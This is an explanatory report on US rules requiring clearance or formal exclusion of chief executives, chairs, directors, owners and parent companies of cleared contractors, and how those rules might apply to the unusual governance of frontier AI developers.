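# Clearance rules for senior officers and directors, and how they would apply to AI company boards

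## Company clearances and the people who run cleared companies

In the United States, a private company may receive classified information only after the government has judged both the company and certain people who run it fit to have it. The company's approval is called a facility clearance, and a person's is called a personnel clearance. Both belong to the National Industrial Security Program, through which federal agencies share secrets with contractors, universities and other outside organizations. The program's rules are in a federal regulation, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The NISPOM requires some company leaders to hold a clearance. For others who could influence the company, the government either requires a clearance or accepts a formal exclusion, in which the board declares that the person will see nothing classified and holds no position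 that would let them harm classified work.

Boards of defense contractors have been subject to this rule for decades. It raises harder questions for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because several of them are controlled in unusual ways. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, a trust elects most of Anthropic's, and founders control other developers through their voting power.

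### Classified information and the two kinds of clearance

Information may be classified only if it meets four conditions in President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the NISPOM cites as its authority on the point. An official with the power to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The subject must fall on a list that runs from military plans and intelligence sources to "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause.

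The classification level depends on how much disclosure could harm national security. Disclosing Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. Under the order, officials who have significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and those who doubt the need to classify at all must leave the information unclassified.

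A personnel clearance makes an individual eligible for information up to one of these levels. To gain access, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", meaning that the particular information is necessary for a particular task. The NISPOM forbids employers to request clearances in order to build "a cache of cleared employees".

A facility clearance does the same for an organization. Despite its name, it has little to do with buildings. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which grants and oversees most facility clearances, described one in a briefing for newcomers as "an administrative determination that a company is eligible for access" (DCSA, 2023). A company needs separate permission to keep classified material on its premises, and it can hold a facility clearance without that permission if its staff read all the material at government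 sites. The regulation's formal term for a facility clearance is "entity eligibility determination".

The confusion can lead to unnecessary work. The *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), prepared for the Pentagon by the nonprofit research organization MITRE, describes a company that already held the equivalent approval from an intelligence organization. When a military department asked for its facility clearance, the company did not recognize the term and needlessly went through the whole Defense Department process. MITRE wants the government to replace the term "facility clearance" with "entity clearance."

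### Sponsors and DCSA

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that the company needs access to classified information for a legitimate US or foreign government purpose. The sponsor can act at any stage when the company needs that access, including bidding. An AI developer therefore could not join the program solely to have the government investigate its staff and inspect its networks as protection against theft. It would first need classified work, or a bid that required access to classified information.

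The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence share responsibility for the program. The Defense Department has by far the most contractors, and DCSA acts for it. The department's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that issued the present rule, put the number of cleared entities under DCSA at about 12,500, including subsidiaries and branch offices. DCSA then also served 33 agencies outside the department.

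A DCSA (2024) slide for small businesses lists the steps in clearing a company. After a sponsor files a request, DCSA checks that the need is real and that the company's paperwork is complete. It looks for signs of risk and starts personnel clearances for the managers who need them. If foreign ownership or another risk calls for it, DCSA negotiates changes to the company's governance or operations. It then decides whether to grant the clearance and, if it does, carries out security reviews for as long as the clearance lasts.

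A company keeps its clearance only while it meets the conditions, which include having cleared people in the required posts. DCSA can end the clearance when the company no longer needs access to classified information, and can revoke it when the company cannot or will not protect the information it holds. A less severe status, invalidation, bars the company from bidding for or winning new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the customer agrees. A board choosing a new chief executive must therefore satisfy DCSA as well as its shareholders, and its customers may also be watching.

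Contractors complain most about getting a facility clearance (FCL) in the first place. One told MITRE, "Can't bid without FCL; can't get FCL without award". The rules allow an agency to sponsor a company that is still competing for the work, but six of MITRE's interviewees reported that contracting staff were unwilling to sponsor newcomers or did not know how. The study drew on 105 organizations and, by design, heard mostly from industry, so it gives the contractors' side. The Pentagon has nonetheless accepted that there is a problem. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for buying commercial technology, announced a plan for a new kind of contract that would speed clearances for startups, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*. Getting sponsored is probably less of an obstacle for a large AI developer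 whose models agencies already want to buy.

### Why leaders come under the rule, and since when

Locks and network controls depend on people who have the power to change them. Under the NISPOM, the senior management official, usually the chief executive, appoints the employees who run security and the insider threat program, and remains accountable for the whole operation. That official must also make decisions in light of classified threat reports, which someone without a clearance could not read. A chief executive or a group of directors could also do harm without seeing classified information, by underfunding the security office, replacing its head, or abandoning a classified program halfway through. The exclusion resolution, the board act that keeps an uncleared leader away from secrets, therefore has two parts. The board first promises that the person will not have access to classified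 information. It then affirms, in the no-influence statement, that the person's position would not let them adversely affect the company's "policies or practices in the performance of classified contracts". The government's test for foreign ownership covers the same two risks, that a foreign party could use its power over the company to reach classified information or to damage classified work.

The rule is older than the regulation that now contains it. Until the 1990s each agency set its own requirements for contractors. According to the Department of Defense, an estimated 21 agencies did so, and a company's contracts could require two different types of safe for the same secret. In April 1990 President George H. W. Bush asked the National Security Council to explore a single program, and Executive Order 12829 created it on January 6, 1993. The Defense Department was meanwhile using the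 January 1991 edition of its own *Industrial Security Manual*, which it replaced in 1995 with the first *NISP Operating Manual (NISPOM)*.

The 1995 manual already contained most of the rules that matter for boards. A company could not apply for its own clearance. The senior management official and the facility security officer, who supervises security measures, always had to hold clearances at the same level as the company's. The government decided which other officials needed one, and the rest had to accept exclusion through a board resolution. That resolution had the same two parts as today's, in nearly the same words. A parent company generally needed a clearance at least as high as its subsidiary's, but the government could exclude the parent instead.

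In December 2020 the Defense Department published the NISPOM as a federal regulation, 32 CFR part 117. It took effect on February 24, 2021, and contractors had six months to comply with most of it. The current text adds the insider threat official to the leaders who must always hold a clearance, and includes a table with wording for the exclusion resolution that boards can copy. MITRE found that the program's overall framework had changed little since 1993, and warned that a revision of the NISPOM may take several years. Some thirty years of practice under much the same terms can therefore help predict how the rule would affect an AI company's board.

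### Model weights and three cases

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files has the model without paying for the research or computing power behind it. That makes the weights an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that in December 2026 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, was working with AI companies against foreign spying.

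People who worry about such theft look to the industrial security program because it already covers thousands of private companies and does much of what an AI developer would find hard to do alone. The government investigates the backgrounds of cleared staff, keeps checking them, and gives managers classified warnings about who is trying to steal from their companies. Companies must run a program to detect insiders who might do harm, report suspicious approaches to their cleared employees, and admit government inspectors, sometimes without notice.

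These rules do not apply to a developer merely because it trains frontier models. The NISPOM protects the government's classified information and applies to organizations that have or are seeking access to it. Weights that a company trains with its own money for its own products are not ordinarily classified. They could meet some of the conditions in Obama's order, since its list of subjects includes technology that bears on national security and an official could probably describe the damage from a theft. They do not meet the ownership condition, because the government does not own them, did not commission them and does not control them.

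The word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions. A model that a company builds for an agency under contract is information produced for the government, and an official could classify it. The status of a model trained further on classified documents is less clear. The 2009 order extends an existing classification to material that restates classified information or generates it "in new form", but gives no guidance on whether a file of learned numbers is such a form. Nuclear weapons are a special case. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data covers "all data" on the design of atomic weapons, and the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations has no condition about who owns the data.

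How broadly the rule on leaders would apply within an AI company depends on which part of the company holds the facility clearance and what the clearance protects. Two of the possible arrangements exist under current law, and a third would require changing the law.

In the cleared-subsidiary case, the developer puts its classified work into a separate subsidiary, and only the subsidiary holds a facility clearance. The government examines the two companies separately and would normally expect the parent to hold a clearance too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), the directive that governs the program, allows the government to exclude the parent when the subsidiary will perform all the classified work. The parent's board can then stay as it is, but the subsidiary cannot share classified information with the parent, so the parent's directors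 are responsible for a business whose classified information they cannot see.

In the whole-company case, the AI developer itself holds the facility clearance. The rule then applies to its own chief executive and directors, and to other officials with "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide" how the company runs. That wording is broad enough that it might also cover a foundation, trust or founder with control over the board. The developer's commercial model weights still fall outside the NISPOM, because clearing the company does not make its own property classified information.

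In the hypothetical protected-weights case, the government extends the rule to a developer's own frontier model weights, whether or not the developer does any classified work. An excluded director would then have to stay away from the weights. At a large company with a handful of classified contracts, a director can often truthfully say that the post gives no power to harm those contracts. That would be harder to say about weights, because an AI developer's whole business rests on them, and decisions about releasing, securing or selling access to them are among the most important its board makes.

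The question in each case is which directors, executives, trustees and controlling shareholders would have to obtain a clearance or give up their powers.

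## What the regulation says about who must be cleared and who may be excluded

The rule on leaders is in two sections of the NISPOM. In the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, section 117.7, *Procedures*, sets out which leaders need clearances. Section 117.9, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, makes the company's own clearance depend on those clearances. Section 117.3, *Acronyms and Definitions*, defines the terms. The agency that oversees the company's security, usually DCSA, makes most of the decisions.

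### Three officials who must always hold a clearance

Every cleared company must have a senior management official, a facility security officer and an insider threat official. The government investigates all three and must find them eligible for classified information at the same level as the company's clearance. They must be US citizens "except in exceptional circumstances". One employee may hold more than one of the posts, depending on the size and complexity of the company's security operations.

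The senior management official is the employee who has "ultimate authority over the facility's operations" and is responsible for the company's policy and strategy. So an outside chair, a trustee or a shareholder cannot hold the post without becoming an employee, however much power they have. A cleared subsidiary has its own senior management official, so the parent's chief executive does not have to take on the role.

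Section 117.7 requires the senior management official to appoint the other two officials, act on classified threat reports, make sure the company has a system of security controls, and stay fully informed about its classified operations. The official must also remain accountable for the whole operation "without delegating that accountability to a subordinate manager". Staff can do the daily work, but an uncleared founder could not run a cleared company indefinitely and leave everything classified to a cleared deputy.

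Each year the senior management official must certify to DCSA in writing that the company has inspected its own security program and corrected any problems it found, that management fully supports the program, and that the other key management personnel have been told the results. Section 117.7 makes no exception for directors whom the board has excluded, so they should presumably be told the results too, without any classified detail.

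The facility security officer directs security measures, and the insider threat official runs the program for detecting staff who may do harm. If different people hold these posts, the security officer must still be an integral part of the insider threat program. A group of related companies may share one insider threat official. DCSA (2026) guidance on these programs requires each cleared company in the group to put that official on its own list of key management personnel, and the official must have real authority over the program. An AI developer could therefore share an official with its cleared subsidiary if the official held a clearance at the subsidiary's level.

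A company that processes classified information on its own computers also needs an information system security manager, cleared to the highest level of information on those systems. That manager is not automatically one of the key management personnel.

### Who else goes on the list

The company must then list its other key management personnel. Section 117.7 describes them as officials who "hold majority interest or stock" in the company, or who have direct or indirect authority to influence or decide matters affecting its management, operations or classified work. DCSA must agree to the list, so the company cannot decide alone to leave someone off.

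Directors plainly qualify, since a board decides how a company is managed. "Indirect authority to influence" is much broader. It could cover someone who appoints directors or can veto major transactions, and the regulation sets no minimum level of influence. The main limit is the word "officials", which leaves out most customers and lenders. It also makes the status of owners unclear, because a shareholder who holds no office is not obviously an official of the company. The regulation probably still covers a controlling owner, since otherwise a person could own a defense contractor and avoid the rule by declining a title.

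Unusual share structures make these rules harder to apply. A founder who owns 15% of a company's shares, with ten votes per share while everyone else has one, casts about 64% of the votes. Whether that is a "majority interest" is debatable, but the founder can choose the board and so has at least indirect authority over management. Section 117.3 defines a parent as an entity that owns at least a majority of another entity's voting securities, meaning securities that carry a present right to vote for directors. A foundation that appoints directors under a company's charter but doesn't own such a majority would not be a parent by that definition, though it could still have indirect authority to influence the company.

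DCSA decides whether to clear or exclude each person on the list other than the three mandatory officials. Section 117.7 contains no criteria for this decision, but the Defense Department's manual provides some, including a rule that the chair must hold a clearance.

So much discretion can produce uneven results. Contractors complained to MITRE that decisions on company clearances were inconsistent and that DCSA representatives in the same region interpreted the rules differently. These complaints were about the whole process, not decisions about directors in particular. In March 2026, DCSA representative Allyson Renzella told the program's advisory committee that the agency wanted a consistent process but would allow different outcomes where the risks differed. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees the program, published the exchange in *National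 Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

A company must do more than clear or exclude everyone on the list. Section 117.9 also requires a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business, and enough cleared employees to carry out the rules. The company must not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests", and DCSA judges whether it does.

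### What a board affirms when it excludes someone

To exclude a person, the company's governing board passes a formal resolution that gives the person's name and position, keeps a record of it, and sends DCSA a copy. Section 117.7 does not require the excluded person to sign anything. Instead, the board makes two different kinds of promises.

The board affirms that an excluded person will not need access to classified information, will not have it, and "can be effectively and formally excluded" from it. The NISPOM defines access as the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", so a director who could log in to the classified network would have access even without reading a file. Companies can keep this commitment with ordinary precautions, such as separate networks and board papers that leave out classified matters.

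In the no-influence statement, the board affirms that the person "does not occupy a position" from which they could harm classified work. Whether this is true depends on the powers of the position and not on the character of its holder, so even a careful and loyal director fails the test if the position is powerful enough. If the statement is false, locks and passwords cannot make it true, and the board has to reduce the powers of the position or ask DCSA to clear the person.

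The hardest case is a person who can replace the chief executive. That person could appoint someone willing to neglect classified work, or pressure the current chief executive to neglect it by threatening dismissal. Directors may reasonably hesitate to sign the statement for such a person, because they would be affirming that power over the chief executive gives that person no power to damage the chief executive's classified work.

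The statement is probably less strict than it looks. The model wording in section 117.7 has a blank for the "name and address of entity" and another for an individual's name and position, so the drafters evidently expected boards to exclude organizations as well as people. The government also allows companies to exclude their parents. A parent holds most of the votes for directors, and directors choose the chief executive. If the power to replace leaders were enough to make the statement false, no board could truthfully sign it for an ordinary parent company. In practice the words must mean something narrower, perhaps that the excluded party takes no part in decisions about classified contracts. But the regulation doesn't state any such limit, and a board has to sign the words as written.

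Requiring a new chief executive to hold a clearance also offers some protection, because the government can reject an untrustworthy replacement. It offers much less protection if a trustworthy replacement takes instructions from an uncleared owner.

The statement can also conflict with the test that puts people on the list. If a director is listed for authority over the business in general, such as its prices or acquisitions, the board can say without contradiction that this authority does not extend to classified contracts. But the board would have to affirm nearly the opposite of the reason for listing someone if that person is on the list because they can influence the performance of those contracts.

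Exclusion can also be partial. If a company is cleared at the Top Secret level and one of its directors holds only a Secret clearance, the board can exclude that director only from Top Secret information. The no-influence statement then covers only Top Secret contracts.

Two cross-references in the regulation are wrong. Section 117.9(f) cites section 117.7(b)(5)(ii) for the exclusion procedure, but that paragraph does not exist. Paragraph (b)(5) covers the managers of classified computer systems, and the exclusion rule is in section 117.7(c)(2). Section 117.9(c)(5) names all three mandatory officials, but the paragraphs it cites stop just before the one on the insider threat official. Both errors look like leftovers from a renumbering. Neither is likely to help a company avoid the rule, because the duties are clear.

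### An invented company

Suppose a software company called Larkmoor Systems seeks a Secret facility clearance through DCSA. It has seven directors: the chief executive, a chair who is not an employee, and five others. An American investor who holds no office owns 60% of the shares, and each share has one vote.

| Person | What the rule requires | What the board signs |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Secret clearance, as senior management official | No exclusion possible |
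| Security officer and insider threat official (one employee or two) | Secret clearance | No exclusion possible |
| Chair | Secret clearance, under the Defense Department's manual | No exclusion possible |
| Five other directors | Clearance or exclusion, as DCSA decides | For each excluded director, the promise of no access and the no-influence statement |
| 60% shareholder | Clearance or exclusion, as DCSA decides | The same two affirmations, if DCSA allows exclusion |

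Larkmoor's board could probably sign a resolution excluding any one of the five directors, because each has one vote in seven and no authority over staff. Together, however, the five are a majority that can dismiss the chief executive. Section 117.7 doesn't limit how many directors a company may exclude, and its model wording concerns each named person's position. The board could therefore sign five defensible resolutions and end up with most of its members uncleared. If all seven directors vote and a simple majority decides, at least two of the five must support the resolutions, since the chief executive and the chair have only two votes.

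The shareholder is a more serious problem. Sixty percent of the votes will normally elect every director, so Larkmoor's directors would be certifying that someone who could remove them all at the next election is harmless. The investor could apply for a clearance or give up enough voting power to make the no-influence statement believable. If cleared after a government investigation, the investor would keep the same powers and the board would not need to sign the statement. If the investor refuses both options and the board will not sign, Larkmoor cannot meet the conditions, even if its whole staff has clearances.

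If a company owned the 60%, it would be Larkmoor's parent. If DCSA let Larkmoor exclude the parent instead of requiring the parent to hold a clearance, Larkmoor's board would again have to make the no-influence statement.

### When the chief executive changes

Suppose that a year after Larkmoor receives its clearance, the board dismisses the chief executive and hires an outsider who has never been cleared. Section 117.9 allows a temporary exclusion while the government investigates the newcomer. During that time, an employee cleared to Secret must be able to carry out the chief executive's security responsibilities. Larkmoor's chair could not do this, because the chair is not an employee.

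The board signs a shorter resolution here, affirming that the new chief executive will have no access to classified information until the government makes a final decision. It omits the no-influence statement, which makes sense because nobody could truthfully say that a chief executive has no power to affect the company's practices. The government therefore temporarily accepts a chief executive who can influence how the company performs classified work without having access to classified information, on the assumption that a clearance is coming.

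The regulation sets no maximum length for this arrangement and leaves guidance to DCSA. It also does not fully explain how a chief executive who is not allowed to read the threat reports can remain accountable for decisions based on them. Presumably the stand-in reads the reports and makes those decisions.

The facility security officer and the insider threat official cannot be temporarily excluded, because a cleared employee must hold each post at all times. If Larkmoor's old chief executive was also its security officer, the new one cannot take over as security officer until cleared. A company that may need to replace its chief executive suddenly therefore has good reason to give the two jobs to different people.

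Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Department office that hears contractors' clearance cases, told the advisory committee that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. That figure covers everyone from technicians to directors, and a chief executive with foreign investments or a complicated private life may be less likely to be cleared. Delay is more common than denial. At the same meeting, DCSA reported a backlog of 3,000 cases awaiting decision at the level of investigation used for Top Secret clearances, and 9,000 at the level used for Secret ones.

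If the government refuses the clearance, the temporary exclusion no longer has a basis, because it depends on a decision being pending. Larkmoor could not use the ordinary exclusion resolution instead, because the senior management official must hold a clearance. It would have to find another chief executive or reorganize so that someone else had ultimate authority over its operations.

### How a company loses its clearance

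A company with no cleared senior management official and no temporary exclusion in force no longer meets the conditions for a facility clearance, but it does not lose the clearance automatically. DCSA may invalidate the clearance, which blocks new classified contracts, or revoke it. Section 117.9 does not require DCSA to invalidate a clearance before revoking it, and sets no deadline for either step.

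Revocation ends all access, and the company must return its classified material to the agencies it came from or dispose of it as DCSA directs. The same duty applies after an administrative termination, the ordinary way to close a clearance that a company no longer needs. A company can request a termination itself, so a board that finds the rule on leaders intolerable can lawfully avoid it by giving up the company's classified business. An AI developer with large commercial revenues and a few classified contracts might accept that loss.

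When an ordinary director loses a clearance, the company may have an easier remedy, because DCSA can agree to exclude the director instead. Contractors have still been uncertain about some of these cases. Charles Sowell, an industry member of the advisory committee, complained in March 2026 that the government had issued no formal guidance on executive orders dating back to January 2025. He was particularly concerned about the removal of clearances from former senior intelligence officials who sit on company boards.

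### Limited clearances and waivers

DCSA can grant a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract, covering only the information of the agency that requested it. That agency must show a compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited, and formally accept the risk. The company must otherwise meet all the normal requirements, so an AI developer whose leaders do not fit the usual pattern would still need the three cleared officials. Limited clearances do offer some flexibility about who fills those posts, because section 117.7 lists them among the exceptional circumstances in which a security official might not be a US citizen. The NISPOM has separate provisions for companies under foreign ownership.

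DCSA may, at its sole discretion, grant an interim clearance while it completes the investigations required for a final one. It withdraws the interim clearance if the company cannot or will not complete the process.

Waivers are broader, because a contractor may ask DCSA to waive provisions of the NISPOM, and section 117.7 does not bar waivers of the rule on leaders. The company must explain in writing why compliance is impractical or unreasonable, identify alternative measures, and propose how long the waiver should last. It cannot act on the waiver until DCSA approves. In principle, a company could use a waiver to keep an uncleared founder in charge. But the requirement to propose a duration suggests that the drafters had temporary difficulties in mind, and a founder's permanent control would not fit that purpose well.

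### The version for nuclear licensees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants and materials, has its own rule for companies that need classified information under its programs. *Key personnel* (1997), section 95.18 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires clearances for only two officials, the senior management official and the facility security officer. Like the Defense Department's 1995 manual, it does not include an insider threat official.

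The commission's exclusion wording applies to "officers, directors, partners, regents, or trustees", and the board must name each of them. The NISPOM's model resolution covers trustees only through the phrase "similar entity official". The commission's no-influence statement is also a little wider. It bars excluded people from positions that would enable them to harm the organization's policies or practices in "activities involving classified information", whether or not the activities are under a contract. For partial exclusions, it refers instead to harm in "the protection of classified information", which is arguably narrower because it leaves out the quality of the work.

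These differences may not last. On June 26, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed to remove duplicate requirements from its facility clearance rules and refer licensees to the NISPOM instead. The public could comment until July 27. If the commission adopts the proposal, its licensees may come under the same three-official rule as defense contractors.

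### Amendments since 2020

As of July 17, 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations listed no amendments to the NISPOM's own rule on leaders (sections 117.7 and 117.9) since its publication in December 2020. The Defense Department amended section 117.1 in August 2021, but only to give its contractors more time to begin reporting foreign travel.

Contractors are pressing for larger changes under the name "NISP 2.0". At the March 2026 meeting, their representatives promised recommendations within about four months, based on a review of the program by AI tools and human experts. The Defense Department announced that a new two-volume version of its own manual would go out for a month of coordination and review. The new manual could change how DCSA treats chairs, directors and owners even if the regulation stays the same.

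Another document, a government policy on clearances for key managers, was already late. LaToya Coleman, who spoke for contractors on clearances, said it had been in development for more than three years. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that a policy on "overhead billet" clearances, apparently the same one, was awaiting the director's signature.

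## How the Defense Department applies the rule to different kinds of organization

DCSA decides which directors, partners and owners need clearances by following Manual 5220.32, volume 1 of the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018). The manual is for government officials and covers agencies that rely on the Defense Department for industrial security. It gives different instructions for each legal form of company. DCSA explains its approach to applicants in its *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021).

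Both documents are old but were still in use when last cited. The department last changed the manual in December 2021, and it still uses DCSA's former name. In March 2026 the Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026) reprinted that version word for word as the current one and added material of its own. The Defense Department was still preparing its new edition that month. The handbook cites paragraphs of the NISPOM that the 2020 regulation replaced, and one of its model resolutions omits the insider threat official from the list of people who must hold clearances. DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025) was still directing applicants to the handbook in March 2025.

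### The chair of the board

The Department of Defense manual requires DCSA to clear the chair of a corporation at the same level as the company. The chair is not among the three officials who must be cleared under the Code of Federal Regulations, so the department could drop the requirement, or extend it to more directors, by rewriting its manual.

DCSA's handbook is just as strict ("The Chairman of the Board must always be cleared"), apparently because of the chair's powers. It says that a chair recruits and hires the chief executive, sets company policies, makes sure managers carry them out, and has the final word when the board is deadlocked. Other directors usually have so little individual authority that they can be excluded instead of cleared, although this can vary from one corporation to another. DCSA's local representative makes the final decision after looking at the corporation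 as a whole.

The regulation doesn't say whether power over the chief executive makes the no-influence statement false, but the handbook helps answer this. It lists selecting the chief executive among directors' ordinary duties and notes that shareholders can remove directors who displease them. DCSA still expects to exclude most directors and shareholders, so it evidently doesn't think that sharing the power to replace a chief executive is enough to require a clearance. A shareholder with "significant control or authority" over the company may need one, but the handbook doesn't define "significant".

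If a company's bylaws provide for rotating the chair among directors, DCSA must clear every director who could take a turn, though the company can receive its facility clearance as soon as the current chair has a personnel clearance. The handbook also requires clearances for vice chairs who could stand in for the chair. On a small board where every director takes a turn, none could be excluded.

A board with no chair faces a stricter rule. DCSA's February 2024 briefing, *The Facility Clearance Process*, lists a "Majority of Directors if no Chair is appointed" among the people who need clearances. The manual's paragraph on corporations contains no such rule, so this appears to be DCSA's own practice. Larkmoor, the invented company with seven directors, needs clearances for two of them, the chief executive and the chair. If it abolished the post of chair, it would need at least four cleared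 directors. A company that hopes to keep its board out of the clearance system therefore has a reason to keep its chair.

The chair also has to act quickly, because a new applicant has 20 days from DCSA's welcome email to submit its corporate documents and 45 days to submit the personal questionnaires of the leaders who need clearances. If a chair later loses a clearance, the Department of Defense manual requires DCSA to invalidate or revoke the company's clearance unless the company immediately removes the chair from the post and excludes them. DCSA then considers how serious the allegations are and what the company has done to end the person's "authority and influence". A former chair might be able to stay as an ordinary excluded director, but only if DCSA believed they no longer had that influence.

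### Corporations, partnerships and universities compared

The table combines the manual's rules with the handbook's guidance. The three mandatory officials need clearances in every kind of organization, so the table lists only the additional people.

| Legal form | Who else needs a clearance | Whom the organization can usually exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Corporation | The chair, and any director who could rotate into the chair; a majority of directors if there is no chair | Other directors, most officers below the chief executive and president, and most shareholders |
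| Limited liability company | The chair of its managers or members, members with power to sign contracts for the company, and nearly all managers | Members who own a share but have little say in management |
| Partnership | All general partners; if they have fully delegated management to an executive committee, that committee's members instead | Limited partners, who invest but do not manage |
| College or university | The president, the chair, trustees who could serve as chair even temporarily, and the chair of an executive committee with delegated powers | Other trustees |

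Whether someone needs a clearance depends more on their power to manage the business than on their ownership of it. General partners have a legal right to manage the business, so DCSA initially assumes that all of them need clearances. A limited partner might have invested more money and still be easy to exclude. The members of a limited liability company own it and may either run it themselves or appoint managers, so DCSA has to read the operating agreement to find out which.

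The manual and DCSA's handbook differ slightly on universities. The manual requires DCSA to clear the chair, while the handbook says a chair "or quorum may need to be cleared", depending on how much authority the trustees have. The handbook also requires a clearance for any other university official who is responsible for classified contracts.

DCSA also uses a company's bylaws or operating agreement to identify its senior management official, whatever titles people use in practice. According to the handbook, a company cannot simply appoint someone to that role. A founder who does not want a clearance would therefore have to give up final authority in the governing documents, not just give a deputy the title.

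DCSA's treatment of people who have power but rarely use it is less clear. The Department of Defense manual requires clearances for shareholders, members or partners if DCSA finds that they "are exercising management authorities". In its 2024 briefing, DCSA said it checks governing documents for control, "whether exercised or not". A founder who could outvote everyone but stays out of management would probably not need a clearance under the manual, but might need one under the briefing. The regulation's phrase "authority to influence or decide" fits the briefing better, because a person can have authority without using it.

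### Parent companies

Under the Department of Defense manual, DCSA must require a subsidiary to exclude its parent company unless the parent itself needs classified information for government work. If DCSA decides to exclude the immediate parent, it must also process every company further up the ownership chain for exclusion, except any that itself needs a clearance.

The exclusion requires two board resolutions. The parent's board excludes the parent from classified information and delegates to the subsidiary "full authority" to act independently in everything related to safeguarding it. The subsidiary's board then formally acknowledges the exclusion and delegation. In DCSA's template, the subsidiary's board also affirms that the arrangement will not harm the subsidiary's security policies or classified contracts.

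This delegation makes it easier to believe that a parent has no harmful influence on a subsidiary, even though it has the votes to replace the subsidiary's whole board. The parent keeps those votes but promises in writing not to direct the subsidiary on security. DCSA's template for corporate parents goes further than the manual by covering the subsidiary's entire responsibility to perform classified contracts. A parent that signed it presumably could not order the subsidiary to move its best engineers off a classified project. The template for a company that is a member of a limited liability company covers only safeguarding.

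The parent's board could presumably repeal the delegation, since nothing in the template makes it permanent. But the parent also agrees to report changes that might affect the subsidiary's eligibility, so if it took back its authority over security, it would have to tell the subsidiary's security officer or DCSA. DCSA could then reconsider the clearance.

An excluded parent also has to give DCSA its governing documents, its ownership records, a list of its key managers with their citizenship, and a form on the whole group's foreign interests. However, according to *Companies in Mitigation Process*, an archived DCSA web page from 2020, a company did not have to process its intermediate US parents for exclusion if it was negotiating one of the three strongest kinds of agreement to limit a foreign owner's influence.

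Some companies plan for exclusion from the start. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide for startups, describes businesses that create subsidiaries only for US government work and design them to meet the requirements of classified operations. An AI developer could do the same if its directors accepted having no say over the subsidiary's security.

### Foreign directors and the citizenship rule

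Only US citizens are eligible for a personnel clearance. A company may still have foreign directors, officers or partners if it is otherwise eligible and foreign influence over it is not too great. The Department of Defense manual requires the company's board to exclude each of these people from classified information and to affirm that they cannot harm classified work. This applies to lawful permanent residents too, because the Code of Federal Regulations counts anyone who is not a US citizen or national as a foreign interest.

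The manual requires that the senior management official "will be a U.S. citizen". The NISPOM is slightly more flexible because it allows for "exceptional circumstances". The manual does make an exception for freight forwarders. A foreign shipping company that handles classified consignments for its own government can have a senior management official of its own nationality if that government vouches for the person. This exception has no obvious use for an AI developer.

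The manual requires a corporation's chair to hold a clearance, and a noncitizen cannot get one. A noncitizen therefore could not chair a cleared corporation without some special arrangement from DCSA, though the manual does not discuss foreign chairs separately. The same person could chair the corporation's excluded parent, because the parent's officers and directors are excluded along with it. A developer's noncitizen chair or chief executive might have to give up the post if the whole company were cleared, but might be able to keep it if only a subsidiary were.

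The manual sets no maximum number of foreign directors, but a board with many of them would still raise the question of foreign control. To assess foreign control, the government considers whether a foreign interest can influence the appointment of even one board member. Excluding several foreign directors might then not be enough, even if each exclusion would be harmless on its own.

### Trusts and foundations

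The Department of Defense manual has instructions for fifteen kinds of organization and arrangement, including freight forwarders, suppliers of temporary staff, and companies that destroy classified paper. The fifteen do not include purpose trusts, which are set up to pursue a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people, or nonprofit foundations that control a business. The table of legal forms in DCSA's handbook also omits both.

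If the manual does not address a company's structure, DCSA must consult the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security before processing the facility clearance. The consultation covers both the company's clearance and the clearances of its leaders. The manual sets out no principles for the Under Secretary's staff to apply, so a company with an unlisted structure cannot predict the result from the text. The handbook advises such a company to talk to its DCSA representative or call the agency's help line.

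It is also unclear whether a trust or foundation would trigger the consultation. The provision concerns the structure of "the company", and an AI developer seeking a clearance would usually be, legally, an ordinary corporation, though one controlled by an unusual kind of organization. DCSA might therefore apply the corporation rules to the developer and then try to fit its controller under one of the existing headings.

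A foundation that owns a majority of the voting shares counts as a parent company, so it could exclude itself and delegate authority over safeguarding in the usual way. A foundation that only appoints directors is not a parent, but DCSA could still require its exclusion, because the manual allows this for "other business organizations" as well as parents, depending on the company's governing documents.

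The rule is harder to apply to a trust, partly because the people who make its decisions are trustees and not shareholders in their own right. The manual's exclusion wording mentions trustees, but lists them with university regents and "similar company officials", which suggests that the drafters had in mind trustees who govern the applicant itself. The rules on foreign ownership also mention trusts, but these are voting trusts, in which a foreign owner hands its voting rights to trustees to insulate the company from the owner's influence. Voting trusts address an ownership problem, so they offer little guidance on a trust that founders created to influence their company's direction.

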